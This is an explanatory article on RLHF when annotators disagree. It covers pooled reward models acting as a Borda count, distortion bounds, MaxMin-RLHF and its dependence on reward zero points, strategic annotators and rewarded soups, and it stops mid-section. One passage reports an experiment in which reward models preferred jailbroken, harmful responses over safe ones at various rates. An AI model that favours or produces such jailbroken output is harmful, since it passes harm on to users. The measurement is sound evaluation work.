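# Personalized and multi-group RLHF for people with different preferences

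## What goes wrong when one reward model is trained on people who disagree?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it to turn a language model that merely continues text into one that answers questions usefully. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF usually uses one reward model for everyone. Personalized and multi-group RLHF instead assume that people have heterogeneous preferences, meaning stable differences in what they prefer. For example, one reader may like a long answer with every caveat, while another finds it annoying.

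### The steps of RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers written by people, which teaches it to follow instructions. Then they show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, since choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that scores response $y$ to prompt $x$, where the score is meant to reflect how much people prefer the response. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it amounts to a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response.

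The bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B the logistic function of A's reward minus B's:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means that people choose A 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. To fit the reward model, developers take $n$ comparisons, write $y_w$ for the response that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost, and minimize

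$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

This loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every response's reward doesn't change any predicted choice. We can therefore learn from comparisons how far apart two responses are on the reward scale, but not how good either is in absolute terms.

The policy then maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty, a term that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage):

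$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift toward responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales, so when $\lambda$ is small, even a slight difference in reward changes the probabilities a lot.

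### Disagreement enters the fit as noise

Now suppose the annotators fall into groups. Group $k$ supplies a share $w_k$ of the comparisons between A and B, and its members choose A with probability $p_k$. The developer pools everything and fits one reward gap $d = r(A) - r(B)$. The expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -\bar p \log \sigma(d) - (1-\bar p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad \bar p = \sum_k w_k p_k$$

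Its derivative is $\sigma(d) - \bar p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = \bar p$. The best single reward reproduces the population-weighted average of the groups' choice probabilities, and nothing else about the groups affects it. A population of identical people, each choosing with probability $\bar p$, would produce the same reward model. In this sense, RLHF treats disagreement as noise around a common truth. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies this assumption as the weak point of the standard approach. Each group's weight is its share of the annotations, not its share of the eventual users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that pooled labels from an unrepresentative set of contractors reflect an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

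Take a detailed answer and a concise one, and annotators who split 80 to 20:

| | Share | Chance of choosing the detailed answer | Reward gap, detailed minus concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 0.65 | +0.619 |
| Minority | 20% | 0.05 | −2.944 |
| Pooled reward | 100% | 0.53 | +0.120 |
| Average of the two groups' gaps | 100% | – | −0.094 |

The pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.53, which gives a gap of +0.120 in favor of the detailed answer. Averaging the two groups' gaps instead gives −0.094, in favor of the concise one. The policy step magnifies these small gaps. If the reference model gives each answer even odds and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the pooled reward yields a policy that writes the detailed answer 92% of the time, while the averaged gap would yield one that writes it 13% of the time.

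The reversal comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens at both ends. If the minority disliked the detailed answer more strongly and chose it 1% of the time instead of 5%, its reward gap would fall from −2.944 to −4.595, but the pooled probability would fall only from 0.53 to 0.522. Even at 0%, the pooled probability would be 0.52, so the pooled model would still favor the detailed answer however strongly the minority disliked it.

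*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which 70% of users slightly prefer one option and the other 30% object to it more and more strongly. The pooled reward keeps favoring that option even as the loss to the population grows without limit. The paper also shows that when rewards are linear in normally distributed features, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people who answer almost at random count more than people who are sure of their answers.

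Averaging the gaps has a long history in welfare economics, but it requires that one unit of reward mean the same thing for everyone. A Bradley–Terry gap measures how consistently someone chooses, not how much they care. Someone may pick concise answers 95% of the time out of mild habit and lose very little by getting a long one. The 80/20 example therefore shows that pooling and averaging can disagree, but it shows that pooling harms the minority more than it helps the majority only if consistency reflects strength of preference.

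### The voting rule inside the reward model

With more than two responses, a reward model fitted to pooled preferences follows a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, given unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the other responses. The result applies to data with hidden context, the paper's term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator was following.

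Halpern and colleagues' proof uses the fact that, at the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero. This means each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so a higher Borda count means a higher reward. The fit is exact for a single pair, as in the 80/20 example, but with three or more responses generally only the averages match, because no single Bradley–Terry model can reproduce a mixture of different ones.

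Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it may determine whether the low-income minority can afford college. The Borda count depends on how often people prefer other content, not on how much the grant matters to those who need it, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not conclude that strong preferences should always prevail, since giving way to whoever holds the most extreme views could also be dangerous.

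The rule can also give annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters have under the Borda count. It also favors compromise answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) constructs a case in which one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and one third mildly prefer medium length. Medium wins the Borda count despite having the lowest average reward. The result also depends on which responses the developer happened to sample. In another of the paper's examples, raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two wins, and collecting more data does not fix this.

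Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking still agrees with average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses. Two groups that differ in size and strength of preference violate that condition. In general, no algorithm can then recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone. The 80/20 example shows why. A population in which everyone chooses the detailed answer 53% of the time would generate the same data, but its average utility gap would be +0.120 instead of −0.094.

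Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect outside constructed cases, using a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on the combined data, then had each model score pairs of responses, one safe and one jailbroken, meaning a harmful response to a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The model trained on the harmlessness half preferred the jailbroken response in 3.7% of cases, the one trained on the helpfulness half in 52.4%, and the one trained on the combined data in 25.1%. Predicting a range of scores for each response and ranking by the low end cut the combined model's rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The disagreement in this dataset came from different instructions rather than different people, but the mathematics is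 the same.

To study differences between people, Aouad and colleagues simulated a panel of personas modeled on real users. The standard reward disagreed with the panel's true average preference on 12% of comparisons. Their own estimator, which fits the direction of each choice and ignores the margin, reduced this to 8%. Its guarantee requires disagreement to be symmetric around the average. On the 80/20 example, it would still choose the detailed answer because 0.53 is above one half.

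### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst that can happen. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility its policy obtains, taken over the least favorable population. A distortion of 1 is perfect and a distortion of 3 means the users may get a third of what was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model in which a parameter $\beta$ multiplies the utility gap. A high $\beta$ means that users reliably choose what is better for them. These are their bounds for large $\beta$ and unlimited data:

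| Method | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Standard RLHF | between about β and the order of β² | at least exponential in β |

The floor in the top row comes from an instance similar to the Pell Grant example. A small minority gets utility 1 from one special response and nothing from the others, while the majority gets a little utility from every response except that one. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that preferences between any two responses split 50/50. The special response has the highest average utility, but nobody could identify it from the comparisons.

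Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the lowest worst-case distortion that any method can guarantee. Instead of training a reward model, it looks for a policy whose responses no other allowed policy would beat more than half the time. If users would pick their worst response over their best one in 1% of comparisons, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the distortion is guaranteed to be at most 2.34.

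The exponential result for RLHF needs a setup where almost all the comparisons involve a response C that the reference model hardly ever produces, and the KL limit keeps the policy from producing it much more often. The reward model fits the comparisons with C well but gets the order of A and B wrong, and these are the only responses the policy can realistically choose between. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparison data and the reference model match.

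Oko, Ulichney and colleagues responded in 2026 with *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, describing RLHF in the subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner". One of them, Nika Haghtalab, also co-wrote the original paper. They analyze RLHF with rewards clipped to a fixed range and trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. In a representative regime, distortion grows like $\beta B$, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. If a response is a thousand times more common in the data, $B$ is at least about 7. When the two distributions match, distortion is of order $\beta$, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor.

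This removes the most alarming claim against standard RLHF and makes the rest a practical question of where the comparisons come from. A developer who samples both responses from the reference model is in the good case. One who reuses a dataset such as PRISM, where people judged responses from many language models, may not be. The floor of β/2 remains, and so does the 80/20 reversal, because with only two responses no change in sampling alters the pooled 0.53. The reply also uses average utility to evaluate policies, and that average can be high while one group gets almost nothing.

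### Three problems

Distortion compares a policy with the best single policy for all users, which is sometimes poor. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the simplest case, with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type prefers a different response, which gives it a utility of 1, and gets 0 from the other. Every policy that treats all users alike achieves an average utility of 1/2, while a policy that chooses responses by user type can achieve 1. A better voting rule cannot close that gap.

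A developer who cannot tell users apart has to choose one policy for all of them, and a single policy may be preferable where everyone ought to get the same answer, as on some matters of truth or safety. The dispute is then about how to combine the groups' rewards. MaxMin-RLHF replaces the average with the reward of the worst-served group, but this makes the result depend on each group's baseline, which comparisons cannot determine because they reveal only differences in reward. Suppose one group's rewards for A and B are 1 and 0 and another's are 0 and 1. Adding 5 to both of the second group's rewards changes none of its choices, but now the lowest reward in any group is 1 under A and 0 under B, so A wins. Adding 5 to the first group's rewards instead makes B win. The average is a tie in every case. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages are unaffected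 by such shifts, so a max–min rule needs an assumption that puts the groups on a common scale.

Offering a range of trade-offs suits people who agree on which qualities are good but disagree about how much each one matters. A developer can train for each quality separately and choose the balance later, as rewarded soups do by blending the trained models.

Variational preference learning aims to learn each person's reward, which requires a different kind of data. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly and strongly divided. Under mild conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preference types, provided the developer records which comparisons came from the same person.

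## If everyone must share one model, can it be made fair to the worst-served group?

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training the shared model for whichever group it currently serves worst. They take the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges an outcome by the welfare of the worst-off person rather than by average welfare. Their method learns a separate reward model for each group of annotators, then trains one policy to raise the lowest expected reward among the groups.

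### What a shared model costs each group

Chakraborty and colleagues first prove a theorem about standard RLHF, which they call an impossibility result. Let $\pi_u$ be the policy that RLHF would produce from group $u$'s own reward. The group's alignment gap is how much worse it does under the shared policy $\pi$:

$$\text{Gap}_u(\pi) = F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi), \qquad F_u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_u(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

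When the policy comes from a pooled reward, the theorem says that

$$\text{Gap}_u \ge \frac{C}{\lambda^2}\,\epsilon_u\,(1-w_u)$$

Here $w_u$ is the group's share of the annotators, and $C$ collects constants that depend on the responses and the policies. $\epsilon_u$ measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups and one pair of answers, it is the difference between their choice probabilities, or 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60 in the 80/20 example. With more groups, it is how much farther $u$ lies from some reference group than any other group does. The minimum gap therefore rises as a group's preferences become more unusual and as its share shrinks.

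The stated bound is stronger than the proof supports. The proof shows that the gap is at least a constant times the squared distance between the pooled reward's parameters and the group's own. By a lemma, this distance is at least a multiple of $\epsilon_u(1-w_u)$. Together these should give $\epsilon_u^2(1-w_u)^2$, but the last line of the proof leaves out the square. Both factors are at most 1, so the error makes the bound too large. In the 80/20 example, 0.48 should be 0.23 for the minority, and 0.12 should be 0.014 for the majority. The proof also drops the constants that make each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so the formula is more useful for showing which way the bound moves as $\epsilon_u$ and $w_u$ change than for estimating the size of the gap.

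The word "impossibility" needs some care too. Substituting the formula for the optimal policy into the definition gives the gap exactly:

$$\text{Gap}_u(\pi) = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_u)$$

A group's gap is zero only when the shared policy is that group's best policy. If two groups have different best policies, any single policy, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, leaves a gap for at least one of them. MaxMin-RLHF can only change how the gaps are distributed between groups.

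### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Annotators rarely come labeled by preference group, so the method has to find the groups. The developer chooses how many to look for and starts with one reward model for each. An expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm then alternates between two steps:

1. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes all of that annotator's choices together most probable.
2. It refits each reward model, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss, on the comparisons from the annotators assigned to it.

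The first step works poorly when each person makes only a few comparisons. Suppose the reward models in the 80/20 example are already correct. After one comparison, EM would put 35% of majority annotators in the wrong group, because they choose the concise answer 35% of the time. After five such comparisons, it would misplace about 5% of them. For minority annotators, the error would fall from 5% to 2%.

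Once the reward models are ready, the policy maximizes

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's expected reward under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. If another group then has the lowest reward, the next update targets that group.

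*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) shows that a max–min problem of this kind has the same solution as maximizing a weighted average of the groups' rewards. The weights are those that make the best achievable score as low as possible. The developer doesn't choose them, and they don't depend on the size of each group.

The algorithm can also misidentify the worst-off group when its reward estimates are poor. *SharedRep-RLHF*, a 2025 method in which the groups' reward models share a representation, includes the probability of this mistake in its error analysis.

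### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues began with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a dataset of movie reviews. They constructed a majority of annotators (80%) that preferred positive text and a minority (20%) that preferred short text. Standard RLHF produced very positive text that was longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about sentiment, so the same review could satisfy both groups.

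The next experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. This time the groups wanted opposite things. In one pair, the first group wanted answers an elementary school student could easily understand, while the second wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. By its fourth iteration, EM had assigned every simulated user to the correct group.

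With one reward model for both groups, accuracy on the PhD-level group's choices depended heavily on its share of the data:

| Ratio of the two groups | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority happens by 2:1, when the model already does slightly worse than chance for that group. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 lowers accuracy by only another 7 points.

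Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's stated preference. These are the percentages of comparisons that each policy won:

| Group's preference | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, 1:1 | One reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school level | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| PhD level | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
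| Concise | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Informative | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly and funny | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The 1:1 column is the fair comparison for MaxMin-RLHF, because the paper describes the users whose data trained the two reward models as evenly split and reports no run of MaxMin-RLHF on skewed data with Tulu2-7B. MaxMin-RLHF leads the 10:1 model by 10 to 15 points for each minority. It also leads the 1:1 model for all six groups, but by an average of only about 3 points. GPT-4 judged only 50 prompts, so each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, and even the largest lead over the 1:1 model, 8 points for the PhD-level group, could easily be chance.

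MaxMin-RLHF wins more than half the time for both groups in every pair. If the groups wanted exact opposites, a win for one would be a loss for the other, and their win rates would add up to 100%. For the first pair they add up to 117.5%, so part of the gain probably came from qualities both groups like.

The experiment also changes two things at once, since MaxMin-RLHF learns separate rewards and maximizes the lowest one. None of the baselines trains a policy on the average of the two learned rewards, so we can't tell how much the max–min objective contributed. Separate rewards may account for much of the result. In a controlled experiment, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found that learning rewards by group narrowed the gaps between groups and improved accuracy.

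### The result depends on where zero is

To find the worst-served group, the algorithm compares one group's reward with another's, even though each group's zero point is arbitrary. The 80/20 example shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy writes the detailed answer, and ignore the KL penalty:

| Where each group's reward is zero | Majority's expected reward | Minority's expected reward | Max–min choice of p |
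|---|---|---|---|
| The concise answer | 0.619p | −2.944p | 0% |
| The detailed answer | −0.619(1 − p) | 2.944(1 − p) | 100% |
| The group's preferred answer | −0.619(1 − p) | −2.944p | 17% |
| The group's less preferred answer | 0.619p | 2.944(1 − p) | 83% |
| A coin flip between the two | 0.619(p − 0.5) | −2.944(p − 0.5) | 50% |

All five rows fit the annotators' choices equally well. If a developer doesn't choose a zero point, it is set by accidents of training, such as how the reward model's weights were initialized. The algorithm Chakraborty and colleagues describe compares the raw scores.

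The group shares also don't appear in the table. A minority of one person in a thousand would affect the policy as much as one of 20%, provided that EM found it.

Wang and colleagues note that if one group's rewards are lower than everyone else's for every response, the policy will largely ignore the other groups. They list several ways earlier methods normalize rewards. One subtracts each group's lowest reward, which gives the 83% row. Another subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns each group's two rewards into +1 and −1 and gives 50%. In this example, the choice of normalization determines which group usually gets the response it prefers.

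Their own method subtracts $\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r_u/\lambda}]$ from each group's reward. This is the value of $F_u$ under the group's own best policy, so applying max–min to the normalized rewards minimizes the largest alignment gap. If $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the reference model gives each answer even odds, the result is the 17% row. This zero point is reasonable to defend because each group gives up the same amount compared with having its own model. Chakraborty and colleagues also use it in their theorem, but not in their training objective.

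The coin flip comes from Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They measure each person's welfare by how much better the model does than choosing at random. When two groups disagree about two answers, max–min with this baseline always produces a coin flip, because any move away from it puts one group below zero.

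### The case for maximizing the average

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy should maximize average reward. Which answer has the higher average doesn't depend on where each group's reward scale has its zero. In the 80/20 example, the concise answer's average is higher by 0.094 in every row of the table. They also prove that only weighted averages have this property. If the ranking must stay the same under any shift in any group's zero, the advantage of one response over another can depend only on the differences between their rewards. Under weak regularity conditions, only a linear function meets this requirement. Weights that aren't equal per person would also meet it, but they would need a justification.

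Maximizing average reward can also leave a group badly served. In the 80/20 example, the policy would always write the concise answer, so 80% of people would never get the one they prefer. The average favors the minority's answer because their reward gap is almost five times as large, but the two gaps can be compared only if a unit of reward means the same thing for both groups. An average also doesn't show how welfare is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but many would think the first is fairer, and a max–min rule would choose it.

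The average is also hard to learn because anonymous comparisons don't determine it, but a little information about annotators helps. If the developer knows which pairs of comparisons came from the same person, they can estimate how much reward gaps vary between people. Shirali and colleagues use that variance to make an approximate correction to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

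A developer can learn the average reward exactly if every type of user labels each pair of answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when a panel with one member of each type is unanimous, the odds that it chose A over B are $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the sum of the types' reward gaps. The developer can therefore learn the average from the unanimous panels and ignore the rest. In the 80/20 example, a panel of four majority members and one minority member would favor the concise answer in 61% of its unanimous decisions, which agrees with the average, but it would be unanimous only 2.3% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must discard the panels that disagree.

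They tested the exact method on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models trained on anonymous data agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test cases, and those trained on unanimous labels on 93.9%. For policies trained with DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. To get the unanimous labels, they sampled the three types' preferences repeatedly until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people. They suggest that learning a reward for each type and averaging them, which uses all the data, may be more practical.

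The first half of that procedure is the same as in MaxMin-RLHF. Once a developer has learned the groups' rewards, whether to average them or raise the lowest is a choice about fairness. Shirali and colleagues say a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people extra weight.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a compromise that maximizes average welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum level. The resulting policy maximizes a weighted average that favors people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. If the designer sets the minimum as high as possible, the result is a max–min policy. They tested this on 2,387 people's preferences over chatbot answers. Without a minimum, both pooled RLHF and the policy with the highest average left some people worse off than a coin flip would. Adding a minimum protected them but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a small number of people.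 The compromise still needs a zero point, since someone has to decide where the minimum lies.

### Annotators who misreport their preferences

The discussion so far has assumed that annotators answer honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when annotators try to influence the final policy. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, and the paper proves that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof.

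The 17% row of the table shows how someone could exploit it. Suppose the majority's annotators exaggerate their preference by choosing the detailed answer 95% of the time instead of 65%. Their reward gap rises from 0.619 to 2.944, which matches the minority's and makes them appear to have as much to lose. The policy then writes the detailed answer 50% of the time instead of 17%.

Averaging is vulnerable to the same trick. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximizes average reward using cautious estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one annotator who falsely claims to care a lot about a feature that nobody cares about can wipe out almost all the welfare this method would otherwise achieve. They prove no comparable result for MaxMin-RLHF.

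With $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences, can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average welfare. For 60 annotators, that is less than 2%. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options.

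Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's reward separately and takes the median, which one person can't move far by exaggerating. Under some restrictions on the available policies, it approaches the best average welfare as annotators and data increase. But the median resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, even when a minority has a real grievance. In the 80/20 example, the median of four majority members and one minority member is +0.619, so the policy would always write the detailed answer.

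Wojtowicz and colleagues study strategyproof rules, under which nobody gains by lying, for people whose utilities are weighted sums of known features. One such rule is to pick a person at random for each question and answer as that person would, so the 80/20 policy would write the detailed answer 80% of the time. In the worst case, this rule achieves almost none of the possible welfare, because a small group may care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. Such cases were rare in their four datasets (kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems), and the welfare losses there were limited.

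They also find that ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof if everyone already chooses their preferred answer every time, the model picks between two options, and it faces the same mix of questions as in training. Nobody can exaggerate their preferences in that case. In the 80/20 example, majority annotators could exaggerate by choosing the detailed answer every time, which would raise its pooled probability from 0.53 to 0.81.

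*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends modeling differences between annotators explicitly, so that attackers can't exploit the average. The result on MaxMin-RLHF suggests this isn't enough, since the method models these differences and people can still manipulate it.

Annotators can also mislead a developer unintentionally. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators have no settled opinion and make up an answer on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent answers produce small reward gaps, so a max–min rule that measures each group's loss relative to its preferred answer would treat a careless group as if it had little at stake.

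## Can the trade-off between rewards be chosen after training?

Pooling, averaging and max–min all require the developer to choose the balance between preferences before training the policy. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) postpone that decision by training one copy of a model for each reward and then taking a weighted average of the copies' parameters. The proportions can be chosen when the model is used, because changing them takes no further training.

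The standard alternative is scalarization, which combines several rewards into one weighted sum before training. Each new set of weights needs its own training run. Covering every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four, whereas a soup takes one run per reward.

If $\theta_i$ is the list of all the parameters of the network trained on reward $i$, the soup is

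$$\theta_{\text{soup}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Averaging the parameters works when every copy starts from the same pretrained model, because fine-tuning usually moves the parameters only a little. Over such short distances, a network's output is roughly linear in its parameters, so averaging the parameters does about the same thing as averaging the outputs. Over larger distances, networks are far from linear, and the method fails for networks trained separately from scratch. In an image-captioning test, averaging the outputs worked somewhat better than averaging the parameters, but it requires running every network each time.

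### Two hypotheses and a case where one fails

Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity, which says that for every reward $R_k$ and every choice of coefficients,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i \alpha_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

The right-hand side is what a developer would get by keeping all the trained networks and picking one at random for each prompt, with probabilities $\alpha_i$. So the hypothesis is only that a soup is at least as good as this random choice among the networks it combines.

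The second, much stronger hypothesis is that soups cover the whole Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one reward without losing on another. If it holds, some soup is optimal for any user whose own reward is a weighted sum $\sum_i \mu_i R_i$ of the training rewards. This lemma follows because the user's best policy must lie on the Pareto front; a policy that beat it on every reward would also have a higher weighted sum. The lemma doesn't imply that the soup's coefficients $\alpha_i$ equal the user's weights $\mu_i$.

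A soup can give every user the best model when, for example, the model has one parameter $t$ and the rewards are $-(t-1)^2$ and $-(t+1)^2$. The experts trained on these rewards have $t = 1$ and $t = -1$. For a user who puts weight $\mu$ on the second reward, the best value is $t = 1 - 2\mu$, which is exactly what a soup with the same weights gives. If the second reward were three times as steep, the best value for a user with equal weights would be $t = -0.5$. A soup can still produce this, but its coefficients must be 0.25 and 0.75.

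With two parameters, this can break down. Let

$$R_1 = -4(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad R_2 = -(x+1)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The experts sit at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and every soup lies on the straight line between them.

| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Second expert, (−1, −1) | −20 | 0 | −10 |
| Coin flip between the experts | −10 | −10 | −10 |
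| Best equal-weight soup, (0, 0) | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Equal-weight optimum, (0.6, −0.6) | −3.2 | −3.2 | −3.2 |

The first hypothesis holds, since the soup easily beats the coin flip, but the second fails because the optimum is better than the soup on both rewards. The first reward is steep in $x$ and the second is steep in $y$, so a good compromise keeps $x$ near the first expert's value and $y$ near the second's. A soup can't do this because it has to move both parameters by the same proportion.

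Rame and colleagues bound this loss for two quadratic rewards whose curvatures line up with the same axes. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two curvatures along any axis, and let $\Delta$ be what each expert loses on its own reward when the other replaces it, assuming both lose the same amount. Then the loss is at most

$$\frac{\mu^2(1-\mu)^2(M-1)^2}{\mu(1-\mu)(M-1)^2 + M}\,\Delta$$

In the example, $M = 4$, $\Delta = 20$ and $\mu = 0.5$, so the bound is 1.8, which is exactly the gap between −5 and −3.2. At equal weights, the bound is 3% of $\Delta$ when $M$ is 2, 17% when $M$ is 10, and never more than 25%. But $\Delta$ grows with the square of the distance between the experts, so even a small percentage can be a large loss.

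### Tests on language models, images and walking robots

For language tasks, Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B using low-rank adapters (LoRA), which train only a small set of added parameters. In the summarization tests, one reward favored completeness and the other factual accuracy. Given a news story about mobs in Malawi killing suspected vampires, the completeness expert mentioned the killings and the no-go zones declared by the UN and the US embassy. The accuracy expert wrote only that vigilante violence had caused "widespread panic and death". The soups between these two experts lost detail gradually.

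Whole fronts were compared by hypervolume, here the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news summaries, scalarization did slightly better, scoring 0.340 to the soups' 0.367. On summaries of Reddit posts, the two nearly tied, with soups at 1.176 and scalarization at 1.186. On technical questions, movie reviews and a helpful-assistant task, scalarization was run only at equal weights, and the soups' front passed through about the same point.

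They also trained four assistant models, each with a different reward model, and averaged them in equal parts. The result balanced all four scores reasonably well. This was an easy test because all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training.

Results on other tasks were mixed. For image captions, soups and scalarization tied when both rewards measured word overlap with human captions. Scalarization did better when one of the rewards was METEOR, a metric that also credits synonyms and that conflicted with the others. Soups did better on image generation with two reward models for aesthetic quality, but did worse when a "not safe for work" reward that conflicted with image quality was added. Scalarization was slightly ahead at equal weights for a simulated humanoid learning to walk, where one reward was for speed alone and the other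 also penalized forceful movements.

Rame and colleagues observe that soups do best when the rewards are similar, and they expect poor results when the rewards are fully opposed. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to serve people who disagree.

### Training the ingredients to mix well

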